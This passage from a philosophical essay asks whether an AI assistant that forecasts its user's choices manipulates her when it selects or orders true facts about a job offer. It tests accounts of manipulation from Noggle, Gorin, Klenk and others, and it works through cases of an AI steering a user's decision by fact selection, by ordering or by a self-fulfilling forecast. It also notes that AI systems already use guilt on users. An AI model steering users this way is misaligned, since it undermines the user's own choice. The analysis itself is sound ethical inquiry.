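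The studies therefore don't settle whether people would call a choice free if they fully believed that someone could predict it, but they do show that people treat being predicted very differently from being steered. Neither scenario quite matches Mara's, because the neuroscientists who predict Jill's vote do nothing to affect it, and those who manipulate her don't do it by answering her question.

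### Knowing a choice and controlling it

The first premise is about conditional forecasts, which today's models cannot make with near certainty. An assistant like Mara's could at most choose whether her odds are 80% or 30%. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because choosing someone's odds can still be manipulation, just as loading a die is cheating even if it doesn't land on six every time.

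The argument also needs the forecasts to vary with what the assistant writes. Suppose that Mara would never leave her father, and that the assistant forecasts a 2% chance of acceptance whatever it writes. It would predict her almost perfectly and have almost no control over her. An assistant that could not forecast at all would still greatly influence people who respond to the order of paragraphs, and would change their decisions without knowing it. The assistant's influence therefore comes from how people respond to messages, and better forecasts only reveal it.

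The second premise is hard to deny once Mara has asked her question. If the assistant says nothing, she has a 50% chance of accepting. Whether silence is a good baseline is a separate question. Shah suggests that an AI could list the ways it might convince someone and ask which ones that person would endorse. This may well be the best option, but the list is also a message, and a good enough predictor could predict its result.

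### Foreseeing an effect and aiming at it

The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended the third premise in *The Methods of Ethics*. He proposed that in exact moral discussion we should count as intended all the consequences we foresee as certain or probable. He thought that people who know a bad result will come with what they want, and act anyway, have chosen that result and can't escape responsibility by saying they didn't desire it.

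This is a good reason to hold people responsible for what they foresee, but a weaker reason to say that they aim at it. Sidgwick himself used a separate word, "motive", for the consequences that a person desires. For example, a man who lies in court to save his father has a bad intention, in Sidgwick's sense, but a good motive.

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that her lump is benign, knowing that she will then cancel her operation. If the biopsy had shown that the lump was malignant, he would have told her so, knowing that she would keep the appointment. What he says depends on the biopsy, not on the decision it will produce. Now suppose a surgeon who needs the fee picks whichever true statements will get her to go ahead. He also foresees her decision, but his choice of words depends on it, because he would switch to other statements if he learned that his usual ones would put her off.

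An effect that nobody foresees can also shape a message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different versions of a website and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as buying a product. The algorithm doesn't need to predict what any particular visitor will do, and it has nothing like a human intention, yet each surviving feature is there because of its effect on people. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation. Either way, foresight is neither necessary for steering someone with a message, as the algorithm shows, nor sufficient, as the doctor shows.

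Mara's assistant is in a more awkward position than the doctor, because no biopsy tells it which true paragraph to put first. It could still decide without using its forecasts. It could follow the order in which Mara raised things, or use alphabetical order, or toss a coin. If it tossed a coin between the salary and her father, the chance that she accepts would be

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%,

which happens to be the forecast for the plain table. Nobody would have picked her decision. But for at least half of the people in her position, the coin would have settled it, which is hardly better from their point of view than if the assistant had. Armstrong makes a similar concession about his own partial remedies, which at best turn the manipulation into a random walk instead of a process with a goal. Avoiding an aim is possible even for a perfect predictor, then, but it does not guarantee that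 the user decides well.

Wei Dai, another participant in that discussion, gives a case where an AI with no bad aim could still do harm. The AI honestly believes that its user should probably adopt some value, says so, and offers to lay out the arguments for and against. But its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, and by making the arguments easy to understand, it also makes them very convincing. The user could ask any number of questions, get honest answers, and still be persuaded of something wrong. Christiano replied that he wants an AI that tries to help people in the way they want, and that he doesn't expect this to rule out moral error. I think Dai's case is one of error rather than manipulation, but it may do as much damage.

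It is also hard to find out what an AI is aiming at. Christiano would ask it what it was trying to achieve in the conversation. Armstrong answered that an AI steering the billionaire could say, without lying, that it was helping him write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specified. Byrnes worries instead that an assistant with no interest in what people conclude would explain things badly. These are problems for a definition based on aims, but they don't show that foreseeing an effect is the same as choosing it.

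### A predictable choice can still be one's own

Even if the assistant did choose Mara's decision, it would not follow that it had manipulated her. Suppose you tell a friend at the station that his train is cancelled. You can be almost certain that he will take the bus, and you may have told him so that he would. If you had kept quiet, he would have stayed on the platform. You have determined his action about as completely as anyone can determine another person's, but you have not manipulated him, because the cancellation gives him a good reason to take the bus.

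Your friend's choice is predictable because he is reasonable. If he sometimes waited for cancelled trains, he would be harder to predict but no freer. As one of Byrnes's commenters noted, people act most freely when their own psychology, rather than their surroundings or someone else's scheming, is the main explanation of what they do. A choice can be free in this sense and still have outside causes. Your news about the train helps cause his decision by giving him something to think about.

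Even if determinism rules out free choice, it doesn't follow that a good predictor does something to Mara that a bad one does not. Some philosophers would say that a choice can't be free if its causes go back to before the chooser was born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument of this kind, which compares life in a deterministic universe to having had your whole mind reprogrammed by someone. If that argument works, it applies to everyone, and Mara would be just as unfree after talking to a friend who was hopeless at predicting her, because her decision has the same causes whether or not an assistant has modelled them.

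Mara's case is troubling because she responds partly to whether the salary or her father's age came first. Those two facts are reasons for her decision, but their order isn't. Your friend responds to the cancellation, which is a reason. A definition of manipulation has to account for this difference, and it can't do so by the accuracy of the forecast, because your friend is even easier to predict than Mara.

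### The crowded train

One might instead conclude that if influence is unavoidable, all of it is innocent. Defenders of nudges sometimes argue this way. A surgeon describing an operation can give its 90% survival rate or its 10% fatality rate, and even if she gives both, one must come first. They ask why it should be manipulative for her to choose the frame deliberately, since she can't avoid framing the decision.

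The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this argument with an example. Jones is riding the subway to a job interview, in a car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people, including a rival for the same job. As the doors close, Jones deliberately bumps the rival out onto the platform to make him late. Jones was bound to jostle his rival anyway, but that does nothing to excuse the shove.

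So although the assistant has to begin somewhere, that doesn't justify beginning with the salary in order to get Mara to accept. The story counts equally against the argument that every answer is manipulative. Jones jostles a dozen people on the way to his stop but shoves only one. In the same way, the assistant can't avoid influencing Mara, but that doesn't mean it must be manipulating her.

Ordinary passengers don't know where their bumps will lead. The story leaves out the passenger who does know, and that case matters for an assistant. When the train lurches, he can steady himself by leaning left or right. He knows that if he leans left, the man beside him will fall out of the door. He has nothing against the man, but he leans left because it is slightly more comfortable. Unlike Jones, he isn't trying to get anyone off the train. We would still blame him, and he could not defend himself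 by saying that people always get jostled on trains.

Sidgwick was right that foresight makes people answerable for effects they never wanted. An assistant that opens with the salary because Mara's message was mostly about money is not manipulating her merely because its forecasts are accurate. But it knows that this opening changes her chance of accepting by thirty percentage points, while a plain table would have changed it by five. It therefore needs a better reason for its choice than an assistant that could not have known.

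## Manipulation as bypassing or damaging reason

The bypassing account defines manipulation by the difference between a reason, such as the cancelled train, and an influence that isn't a reason, such as the order of the paragraphs Mara reads. Its defenders disagree about how much a manipulator has to interfere with someone's reasoning. The answer determines whether the account applies to an assistant that tells the truth and predicts its user well.

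### Influence that skips deliberation

The strictest version covers only influence that doesn't involve the target's deliberation at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a subliminal advert that works as well as people imagine such adverts do. A viewer is exposed to the words "Drink Coke" without noticing them, and buys a Coke without deliberating. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) adds an example from Harry Frankfurt, in which an imaginary controller can determine what another man chooses by setting the activity in his brain.

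Real manipulators can rarely do anything like this, and none of the tactics Irving might try on Tonya would qualify. Gorin's counterexample is a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes scripture at rallies to attract religious voters. He manipulates them through their reasoning, since his plan works only if they notice the quotations, infer that he is like them, and treat this as a reason to vote for him. An assistant that can only write is in much the same position, because Mara has to read and understand its answer before the answer can change her mind.

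### Influence that is not a reason

Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This could mean that manipulation brings something other than reasons into deliberation. Bioethicists have mostly defined manipulation just as broadly. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby 2012) reports that they usually put rational persuasion on one side and coercion on the other, and call everything in between manipulation.

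That is too broad. Putting graphic pictures on cigarette packets and wearing a suit to an interview would both count as manipulation. So would asking a child how he would feel if someone took his toys, because the question works by making him imagine a feeling. Replying that feelings are sometimes good reasons doesn't solve the problem, because guilt trips also work through feelings. We would still need to know which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is close to the question we started with.

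*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) treats manipulation as a matter of degree. It calls a statement manipulative if it does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This is more plausible than ruling out all non-rational influence, but somebody has to decide how much engagement is sufficient.

### Influence that makes reasoning worse

A third group of philosophers looks at what the influence does to the target's reasoning. Jason Hanna holds that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that make deliberation worse. Gorin, in later work, describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason.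 The cigarette picture is not a problem for these definitions, because it may help a smoker take seriously a danger he already knew about.

Gorin (2014) distinguishes two ways a manipulator can damage someone's reasoning. He can create a disturbance, as when a man who doesn't want to go to the theatre sets off his companion's compulsion to check the stove, so that she turns back. Or he can exploit an existing flaw. Gorin imagines Ms Jackson, who is ninety, very ill, and insists on an expensive treatment that her doctor thinks futile. The doctor tells her the 10% death rate instead of the 90% survival rate, and she decides against it. He has led her to a decision that doesn't fit her own values, without frightening or confusing her.

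Gorin uses examples to argue that manipulation need not even damage reason. In one, James stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques, who is convinced that life without God would not be worth living. James looks for the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, intending that he will kill himself. After a period of reflection, Jacques does. James has manipulated him, but Jacques reasoned calmly and acted consistently with everything he believed.

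Gorin considers the reply that Jacques's reasoning did fail, because he should never have believed that a life without God was worthless. This reply changes the aim of good reasoning from serving a person's beliefs and values to matching the reasons there really are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other possible aims, including matching moral or prudential reasons, and says this whole approach is hard to evaluate until its defenders choose among them.

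This difficulty affects definitions that researchers already use. The definition in Akbulut and colleagues' Google DeepMind study is very close to the view that Gorin argues against, and James's case is a problem for it because he neither circumvents nor depreciates his cousin's capacity to reason.

### Faulty beliefs, emotions and attention

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, pictures belief, desire and emotion as levers, each with an ideal setting, and says that manipulating people means trying to move their levers away from the ideal. Ideally, beliefs are true, desires match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions suit the situation. He adds that people should attend to a belief only if it is true and relevant to the matter at hand.

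The ideal for attention matters most for an assistant that never lies. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried about layoffs at work. While she and Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to resist him. He doesn't have to say anything false. Omissions can work the same way, as when a charity collects for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes on salaries and other overheads. *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* applies this idea to nudges that make a fact more noticeable. Such a nudge is manipulative if and only if it gives the fact more prominence than its relevance and importance deserve.

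On this view no technique is manipulative in itself. Vividly describing starving children can be manipulation or honest moral persuasion, depending on whether the speaker is trying to move the listener away from the right response or towards it. Anne Barnhill defines manipulation in much the same way, but adds that the resulting lapse is typically not in the target's interest. This condition would make Mara's case harder to classify, since either city might suit her.

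Nagging is the standard counterexample. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times doesn't give his parents a false belief or, apparently, an inappropriate emotion. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle responds with the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. Giving in to pressure against one's better judgment is one such mistake, so the account covers parents who buy the phone while still thinking they shouldn't, though not obviously those who decide that buying it is worth it for a quiet house.

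Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, offers further cases against Noggle's earlier version. A husband who cooks badly tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. A politician wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment, about which she cares nothing. Klenk thinks both are manipulating, but neither seems to be trying to give anyone a faulty belief or emotion. (His own definition depends on how carelessly the influencer chose the method.)

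Philosophers still disagree about this. Noggle says in his Stanford Encyclopedia article that his explanation of pressure may not convince everyone, and he cites Shlomo Cohen's doubts. *Manipulation*, by De Marco and Davies, introduces a debate between Noggle and Cohen in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, with replies from four other authors due in March 2027.

### Six true considerations

To see what these definitions imply for an assistant, suppose six facts bear on Mara's choice. Each fact's weight is how much it would count with her if she thought about it carefully, and positive weights favour accepting the job.

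| Fact | Weight |
|---|---|
| The salary is higher | +3 |
| The work is more interesting | +2 |
| She likes the new city | +1 |
| Her father is ageing | −3 |
| She would leave her friends | −2 |
| Moving is a lot of trouble | −1 |

Mara will attend to only three of these facts and choose by adding up their weights. This isn't foolish. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) describes a similar method, the Tallying Heuristic, as one of several shortcuts by which people decide based on a few considerations instead of surveying them all.

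The assistant can predict all of this. If it shows her the salary, the work and the trouble of moving, she gets

3 + 2 − 1 = +4,

and accepts. If it shows her father, her friends and the city, she gets

−3 − 2 + 1 = −4,

and declines. Everything she reads is true, both selections include a fact from the other side, and she adds correctly each time. The result doesn't depend on the adding, either. If she simply went by the weightiest fact in front of her, she would reach the same two decisions.

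There are twenty ways to choose three facts from six. Nine lead her to accept, nine lead her to decline, and two leave her undecided. An assistant that picked three facts at random would therefore determine her decision nine times in ten without knowing it, but one that can forecast her response well can choose whether she accepts or declines.

Under the strictest version of the bypassing account, Mara is not manipulated, because her deliberation produces the decision. Nor is she manipulated under the version that defines manipulation as influence by something other than reasons, since a higher salary and an ageing father are both reasons. Counting the selection of facts as a non-rational influence would make almost every answer manipulative, because almost every answer leaves something out.

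Parmer argues that good reasoning does not protect people from being steered. People can reason well while someone nudges them, and because they do, the designer of the nudge can rely on them to guide themselves towards the designer's own ends. The assistant could not steer Mara so precisely if she sometimes forgot to count her friends or changed her weights from day to day.

The versions about damage and mistakes do better, because their defenders can say that the assistant misdirected Mara's attention. This reply works well when her reasons clearly favour one side. Suppose the salary counted for +5 instead of +3, so that the six facts added up to +2. The selection with her father, her friends and the city would still add up to −4, and she would turn down a job she should take by her own weights. If the assistant chose those facts to bring this about, Renzo and Noggle could both call it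 manipulation. They could say the same of an assistant with poorer forecasts that did this for the same purpose, so accurate forecasting is not by itself what makes the act manipulative.

They can say this only because the weights in the example determine how much attention each fact deserves. Outside the example, someone has to supply that standard.

### Whose standard of attention

Noggle acknowledged in 1996 that there is no procedure for deciding what is relevant, and that this had troubled artificial intelligence researchers for some time. Reasonable people also disagree about which emotion suits a situation. He saw three possible standards: what the influencer thinks the target should attend to, what the target thinks, and what is objectively correct.

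He judged manipulation by the influencer's own view of what is relevant. People lie when they say what they believe to be false, even if it turns out to be true, and he thought manipulation should work the same way. He also thought it made little sense to forbid people to manipulate unless they could tell when they were doing it, and people know what they think is relevant even if they may be wrong about it.

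The drawback of this choice is that sincere people cannot manipulate. Noggle accepts that a racist who tries to stir up racial fear, and sincerely believes the fear is warranted, is not manipulating anyone, although he is doing something that may be worse. *Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan 2023), a doctoral thesis that defends and extends Noggle's account, includes the sincere manipulator among the problems it has to address.

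The problem is worse for an assistant, because its views about what matters come from its training. Suppose the people who rated its answers during training cared a lot about careers. The assistant might then sincerely treat a higher salary as more important than an ageing parent, and steer thousands of users towards distant jobs without manipulating any of them under this definition. A developer could even make a manipulative model count as non-manipulative by changing what it considers relevant, without changing its answers.

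Using Mara's own standard avoids that result. Noggle objected that influencers often don't know what their targets consider ideal, but an assistant that knows Mara well is more likely to know this than most people are. That helps only if it has learned what she thinks should count, which is different from what she will do. The smart pantry predicted its owner's snacking perfectly and still got her wishes wrong. Mara may also be asking for advice because she hasn't decided how much her father's age should count, and so has no settled standard for the assistant to follow. A person's own standard can also be terrible, as in the case of James, who respected everything Jacques believed about when life was worth living.

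Hanna prefers an objective standard, by which the racist would count as manipulating people, and perhaps James would too. But the people who apply it may mistake their own preferences for the objective truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over a book in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller called various sales practices manipulative. Sarah Skwire accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Whether or not she was fair, a developer who specified the correct weight of a salary relative to that of an ageing parent would be open to the same complaint, and would impose that weight on every user.

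Ordinary usage doesn't help to choose among the three. Barnhill thinks that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on exactly this point.

Whichever standard we use, we also need a baseline to compare the answer with. Dowding and Oprea, writing on manipulation in politics and public policy, complain that many philosophical accounts ignore how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. Mara will overlook three facts out of six whatever the assistant does. Noggle allows for this in a footnote, saying that manipulating people means trying to make them fall further short of the ideal than they already do.

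So we need to know what Mara would have thought about on her own. Suppose she was excited about the offer and would have considered only the salary, the work and the city, which add up to +6. The assistant replaces the city with the trouble of moving, and her total falls to +4. This is closer to the true total of zero, so the assistant has improved her reasoning. It has also left out her father and her friends, and she still accepts.

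### When the reasons balance

With the original weights, the six facts add up to zero, so neither accepting nor declining would be a mistake. Even if Mara, the assistant and any objective judge all agreed on the weights, so that it didn't matter whose standard was used, it would still be unclear which three facts the assistant should show.

The assistant could show her the most important considerations. The salary and her father come first, at 3 each, and they cancel out. The work and her friends are equally important, so a rule based on importance cannot decide which of them takes third place. If the assistant shows her the work, her total is +2 and she accepts, but if it shows her friends, her total is −2 and she declines.

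Or the assistant could try to give her an accurate impression of the balance. Only two selections add up to zero. One is the salary, her friends and the trouble of moving, which leaves out her father. The other is her father, the work and the city, which leaves out the salary. It would be strange to call either a fair summary.

No selection of three facts satisfies both rules, because the salary and her father cancel out and any third fact then favors one side. Four facts would be enough, since the salary, her father, the work and her friends include the most important considerations and add up to zero. So part of the problem is Mara's limited attention. An assistant would help her if it could get her to consider one more fact, but a longer list won't do that if she stops reading after the third item.

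A better objection to the selection that adds up to +4 is that it leaves Mara thinking the reasons strongly favor accepting when they are evenly balanced. That belief is false by her own weights, so a defender of the Mistake Account can object to it even though accepting the job is not itself a mistake. But the same objection applies to eighteen of the twenty selections. If giving her a false impression of the balance were enough for manipulation, almost any short answer would be manipulative, much as in the argument that a good predictor cannot avoid manipulating. Noggle's 1996 definition avoids that conclusion by requiring an intention to lead her astray.

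The assistant can also correct the impression by telling Mara that it has left out facts on both sides and that, as far as it can judge, they roughly balance. A good definition should require a correction like this whenever a short answer would otherwise mislead.

Suppose it does, and she believes it. She knows that her reasons don't settle the question, but she still has to decide. The last thing she reads may well determine her choice, and neither choice would be a mistake. If the assistant put her friends last to get her to stay, many people would still say it had manipulated her. Renzo and Noggle would find that hard to explain, because she responded adequately to her reasons and ended up with no false belief about them.

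## Manipulation as hidden influence

If the assistant mentions Mara's friends last to get her to stay, she may correctly weigh everything she reads and still not know that the order made the difference to her decision. Under the hidden-influence account, this is manipulation because she doesn't know what influenced her. The account fits the way people talk about puppet masters and pulled strings, and people can apply it without first deciding how much attention her friends deserve.

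### From Ware to online manipulation

An early version comes from political theory. Ware (1981) wrote *The Concept of Manipulation* to show why manipulation matters for democracy. On his view, the targets of manipulation either don't know or don't understand how someone is influencing them.

Alan Strudler offered a sufficient condition for manipulation in 2005 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Someone manipulates you if they change your behaviour through a chain of events that works only because you are unaware of it. A shop that raises a price in May so it can advertise a discount in June meets this condition, because the discount would not attract customers who knew about the increase.

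*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most influential recent version, in a discussion of online practices such as behavioural advertising. It adds the condition that the target could not easily become aware of the influence. This condition matters because people often overlook things in plain view. A commuter may not notice that a billboard made him hungry, but he would probably remember the billboard if he asked himself why he wanted a burger.

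Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the hidden-influence account but explains its appeal. The account separates manipulation from coercion, which is open (a robber wants you to see the gun). Without hiddenness, the two are hard to distinguish. When people know what someone is doing to them, it looks like coercion if they go along unwillingly, and it is hard to say what is wrong if they go along willingly.

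### Guilt trips and other open manipulation

Klenk's main counterexample is a guilt trip, which he takes from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels. He has manipulated her, although she could clearly see what he was doing.

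Klenk adds a digital case. Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly how targeted advertising works. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She had not planned to have children and tries to ignore the adverts, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk thinks the adverts are manipulating her even though she understands their purpose and method.

Defenders of the account can answer such cases by saying that Janice's father coerced her if she could not resist, and that she simply acted on a bad reason if she could have resisted and didn't. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, disputes the first half of this reply. Drug companies often choose attractive sales representatives to visit doctors. The doctors know what these visitors want, and the visits still sell drugs, but nobody would say the companies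 coerced the doctors. Cohen also points out that people normally have more control over an influence when they recognize it, so if an open guilt trip were coercion, a secret one would be even more coercive.

The second half is harder to refute, because Janice did consider her parents' fear and gave it weight. But it only moves guilt trips into another category, so a developer who adopted the account would still need a separate rule against them. That rule is needed because AI systems already use guilt and appeals for sympathy on their users, according to research that *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reviews.

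Klenk's second objection does not depend on examples of open manipulation. Suppose a car salesman tells a buyer to imagine his colleagues' faces when they see him in the more expensive model. If the buyer sees through this, then on the hidden-influence view the salesman has not manipulated him, although he did exactly what he would have done to a more gullible customer. An assistant could likewise send two people the same reply and manipulate only the less perceptive one. Klenk worries that if this view were adopted, governments would find it easier to educate the public than to restrain the manipulators.

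Defenders could say instead that manipulation is attempted hidden influence, whether or not the target sees through it. Klenk replies that some of them explicitly reject this change, and that it would weaken their argument that manipulation is growing, which relies on more influence actually being hidden. I still think the change is worth making for an assistant, because a developer can control what the assistant attempts but not how perceptive its users are.

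### What a user could easily notice

Whether Mara could easily become aware of an influence depends on how well she knows herself, and people are often wrong about what influenced them. She may realize that a paragraph about her father upset her, but she is much less likely to work out that she would have accepted the job if that paragraph had come second.

Suppose that ten features of an answer affect Mara's decision, such as its length, its order and its examples, and that she could notice three of them if she tried. The other seven are hidden from her whoever writes the answer. Klenk suggests that the hidden-influence account should cover only influence that someone hides intentionally, which seems right, since nobody manipulates Mara by accident. An older assistant that knows about only those three features cannot be hiding the rest. A newer one that knows about nine can foresee six effects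 that she can't. If going ahead with an influence you know the other person can't see counts as hiding it, the newer assistant hides six influences and the older one hides none, even if they give identical answers.

The same thing happens with helpful answers. Suppose an assistant has noticed that a user understands statistics better when the examples are about football, and she has never noticed this herself. She asks about a drug's side effects, and the assistant explains the risk with a football example. She understands the risk correctly and decides not to take the drug. She could not easily have discovered why this explanation worked when others had not, so the account seems to classify it as manipulation. The better an assistant knows its users, the more of its good explanations will fall under the definition.

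A defender could insist that hiding something means wanting it to stay hidden. The football example would then not count as manipulation, but neither would the case of an assistant that puts the salary first to get Mara to accept and doesn't care whether she finds out.

A better defence starts from Sunstein's question about what an influencer would have to reveal. A government that puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets doesn't explain the psychology that makes them effective. Defenders of the hidden-influence account answer that it doesn't have to. Smokers rightly assume that health officials put the pictures there to discourage smoking, and they have a rough idea of how the pictures work. The influence would be hidden if that assumption were false, for example if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the pictures so that people would drink instead.

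This rule handles both of the assistant's answers well. A user would not be surprised to learn that the assistant chose an example she would understand, but Mara would be surprised to learn that it mentioned the salary first because it wanted her to go. Better forecasts don't change either result. The rule's weakness is that it depends on what users assume. If people came to expect assistants to steer them, steering would no longer go against their assumptions, and a developer could comply with the rule by becoming known for steering users.

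### When only the aim has to be hidden

The assistant's aim is what would surprise Mara, so perhaps only the aim has to be hidden. Bělohrad (2019) argues in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. In *On the concept of political manipulation*, Whitfield (2020) defends a related view, that manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and make those intentions deniable. For example, Othello knows that Iago is influencing him but thinks Iago is a friend.

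This version handles accurate forecasts well. An assistant that doesn't care whether Mara takes the job has no such aim to hide, however well it predicts her. But the version doesn't cover a teenager who nags for a phone, since his parents know exactly what he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Whitfield's appeal to deniability helps, because nagging works even when the nagger can't deny what he is after. An assistant that tells the truth poses the opposite problem, because it can deny almost any aim. It can always say, for example, that it opened with the salary because Mara's message was mostly about money.

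The method can also be hidden when the aim is not. In one of Cohen's examples, a company makes its tranquillizers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers buy more of them than of a rival's orange pills, and wrongly think the blue ones are stronger. Cohen says the company has manipulated their judgment, even though every customer knows it wants to sell drugs.

An assistant could steer Mara just as openly. Recall the six facts about her job offer, of which she attends to only three. The assistant tells her, "I would like you to take this job." She responds sensibly, by subtracting 5 from whatever its three facts add up to. The salary, the work and the trouble of moving used to be enough to make her accept, but now they give

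3 + 2 − 1 − 5 = −1,

and she declines. The assistant can predict this too, so it replaces the trouble of moving with the attractions of the city:

3 + 2 + 1 − 5 = +1.

She accepts. The assistant told her the truth about the job and about its own aim, but it still chose her decision. She could protect herself by subtracting 7, but then she would also turn down some jobs she should take.

### Telling the user the forecast

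In this example, Mara knows the assistant's goal but not its prediction of what she will do. The assistant could fix this by ending its answer with the prediction, but hearing it may change her decision and make the prediction wrong.

Let f(p) be the probability that Mara accepts after the assistant tells her that the probability is p. The forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p, so that it is still accurate once she has heard it. Suppose that

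f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

If the assistant says 80%, her probability becomes 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68, and the forecast is 12 points too high. If it had said 68%, her probability would have been about 61%. Repeating the correction moves the forecast toward 50%, the only forecast that equals the probability it produces, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

In Mara's case, 50% also happens to be the plain forecast, so hearing it doesn't change her chance of accepting. Another user might respond to forecasts in the same way but have an 80% chance of accepting if the assistant says nothing. The only accurate forecast the assistant could give her is still 50%, and giving it would lower her chance of accepting by 30 percentage points.

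Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied whether a public prediction can be correct when people react to it, and Herbert Simon studied the same problem for election forecasts that year. Both papers used a fixed-point theorem to show that a correct prediction can exist. We can plot f for one person as a curve, with the forecast she hears on the horizontal axis and her resulting probability on the vertical axis. A forecast is self-consistent where the curve meets the diagonal, on which the two are equal. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve can't be below the diagonal at a forecast of 0 or above it at a forecast of 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

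The condition about jumps matters because a person might respond very differently to "you probably will" and "you probably won't". The table compares the first example with two people who respond that way.

| How she responds to the forecast p | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|
| Moves part of the way: f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p | 0.5 |
| Does the opposite: f(p) = 0.9 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.1 | None |
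| Conforms: f(p) = 0.1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

For the person who does the opposite of what she is told she will do, every forecast the assistant tells her is off by at least 40 percentage points. The assistant can still predict her very well in private. For example, it knows that if it tells her 20%, she will accept nine times in ten. But it can't tell her any forecast that will be accurate when she acts. If openness required telling her an accurate forecast, nobody could be open with her, and it would be odd to call the assistant manipulative because its user is contrary.

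The person who conforms is more worrying. The assistant can tell her that she has a 10% or a 90% chance of accepting, and either forecast will come true. Of every hundred people like her, ten accept after the first forecast and ninety after the second, so the choice of forecast determines whether at least eighty of them accept. That is a larger effect than the choice between opening with the salary and opening with Mara's father could have. The assistant can steer her with a true forecast, whereas it would have to lie about its forecast to steer the contrary person. Checking its forecasts against what people did would show only how accurate they were.

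Smooth responses can have this problem too, since an S-shaped curve can cross the diagonal three times. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) revisited Grunberg and Modigliani's question using a model of markets under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

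The assistant could instead tell Mara that people in her position usually accept if the answer starts with the salary and usually decline if it starts with the father. This stays true after she hears it, because it describes answers given without this warning. It also tells her what she most needs to know, that the order matters. But the warning also affects her. If the assistant can forecast that effect, it again knows something about her decision that she doesn't, and to disclose that too, it must again look for a self-consistent forecast.

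### How people respond to being predicted

Real people seem to react to the mere existence of a forecast. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four studies with 1,305 participants, based on a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. In the main version, Box A holds $1 and Box B holds either $3 or nothing. A participant can take both boxes or only Box B. Without revealing the prediction, the researchers say that an AI has already predicted the choice, and that Box B contains the $3 only if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B.

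Whatever is in Box B by now, taking both boxes pays a dollar more. But someone who trusts the predictor may think, "If I take only Box B, it will have predicted that, and I'll get $3." In the first study, 41% of participants left the sure dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second study, the figures were 42–45% with the AI and 15% with a random device. Taking the two studies together, which had 801 participants, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. (Odds compare those who gave it up with those who didn't, so this does not mean 3.39 times as many people.)

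There was no real predictor. Participants in the second study's AI groups had no information about the AI's record, but guessed that it was right about 62% of the time. That accuracy is too low to justify giving up the dollar, even for someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what was predicted. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking only Box B returns 3q dollars on average, and taking both returns 1 + 3(1 − q). The first is larger only if q is above two-thirds. At 62%, the averages are $1.86 and $2.14. Some participants may have guessed above two-thirds, but those who left the dollar did not trust the AI significantly more than those who took it.

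Naito and Shirado also had people play five rounds in which they saw the AI's prediction after each choice. The AI made the same prediction every round, yet its overall accuracy rose from 51% to 59%. The researchers compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it resembles the user who conforms. But players may have been learning about the boxes instead of conforming to the prediction. The accuracy rose mainly in the group where the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty and players had to take Box A to earn anything.

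The effect also occurs when a human expert makes the prediction. In a third study, people made similar choices in everyday stories, such as one about a job interview. They gave up the sure benefit in 11% of cases with no prediction, 27% with an AI's prediction and 37% with a human expert's. The people whose choices were predicted all knew about the prediction, so telling Mara that the assistant has predicted her decision could affect what she decides, even if the assistant never says what the prediction is.

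### What disclosure protects against

Some influences also work just as well when people know about them. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form recording which treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. One option was the default. The researchers told some people about the default before they filled in the form, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The default still influenced what people chose. Cohen mentions a purer case, growing evidence that placebo pills can help patients even when their doctors tell them the pills are placebos.

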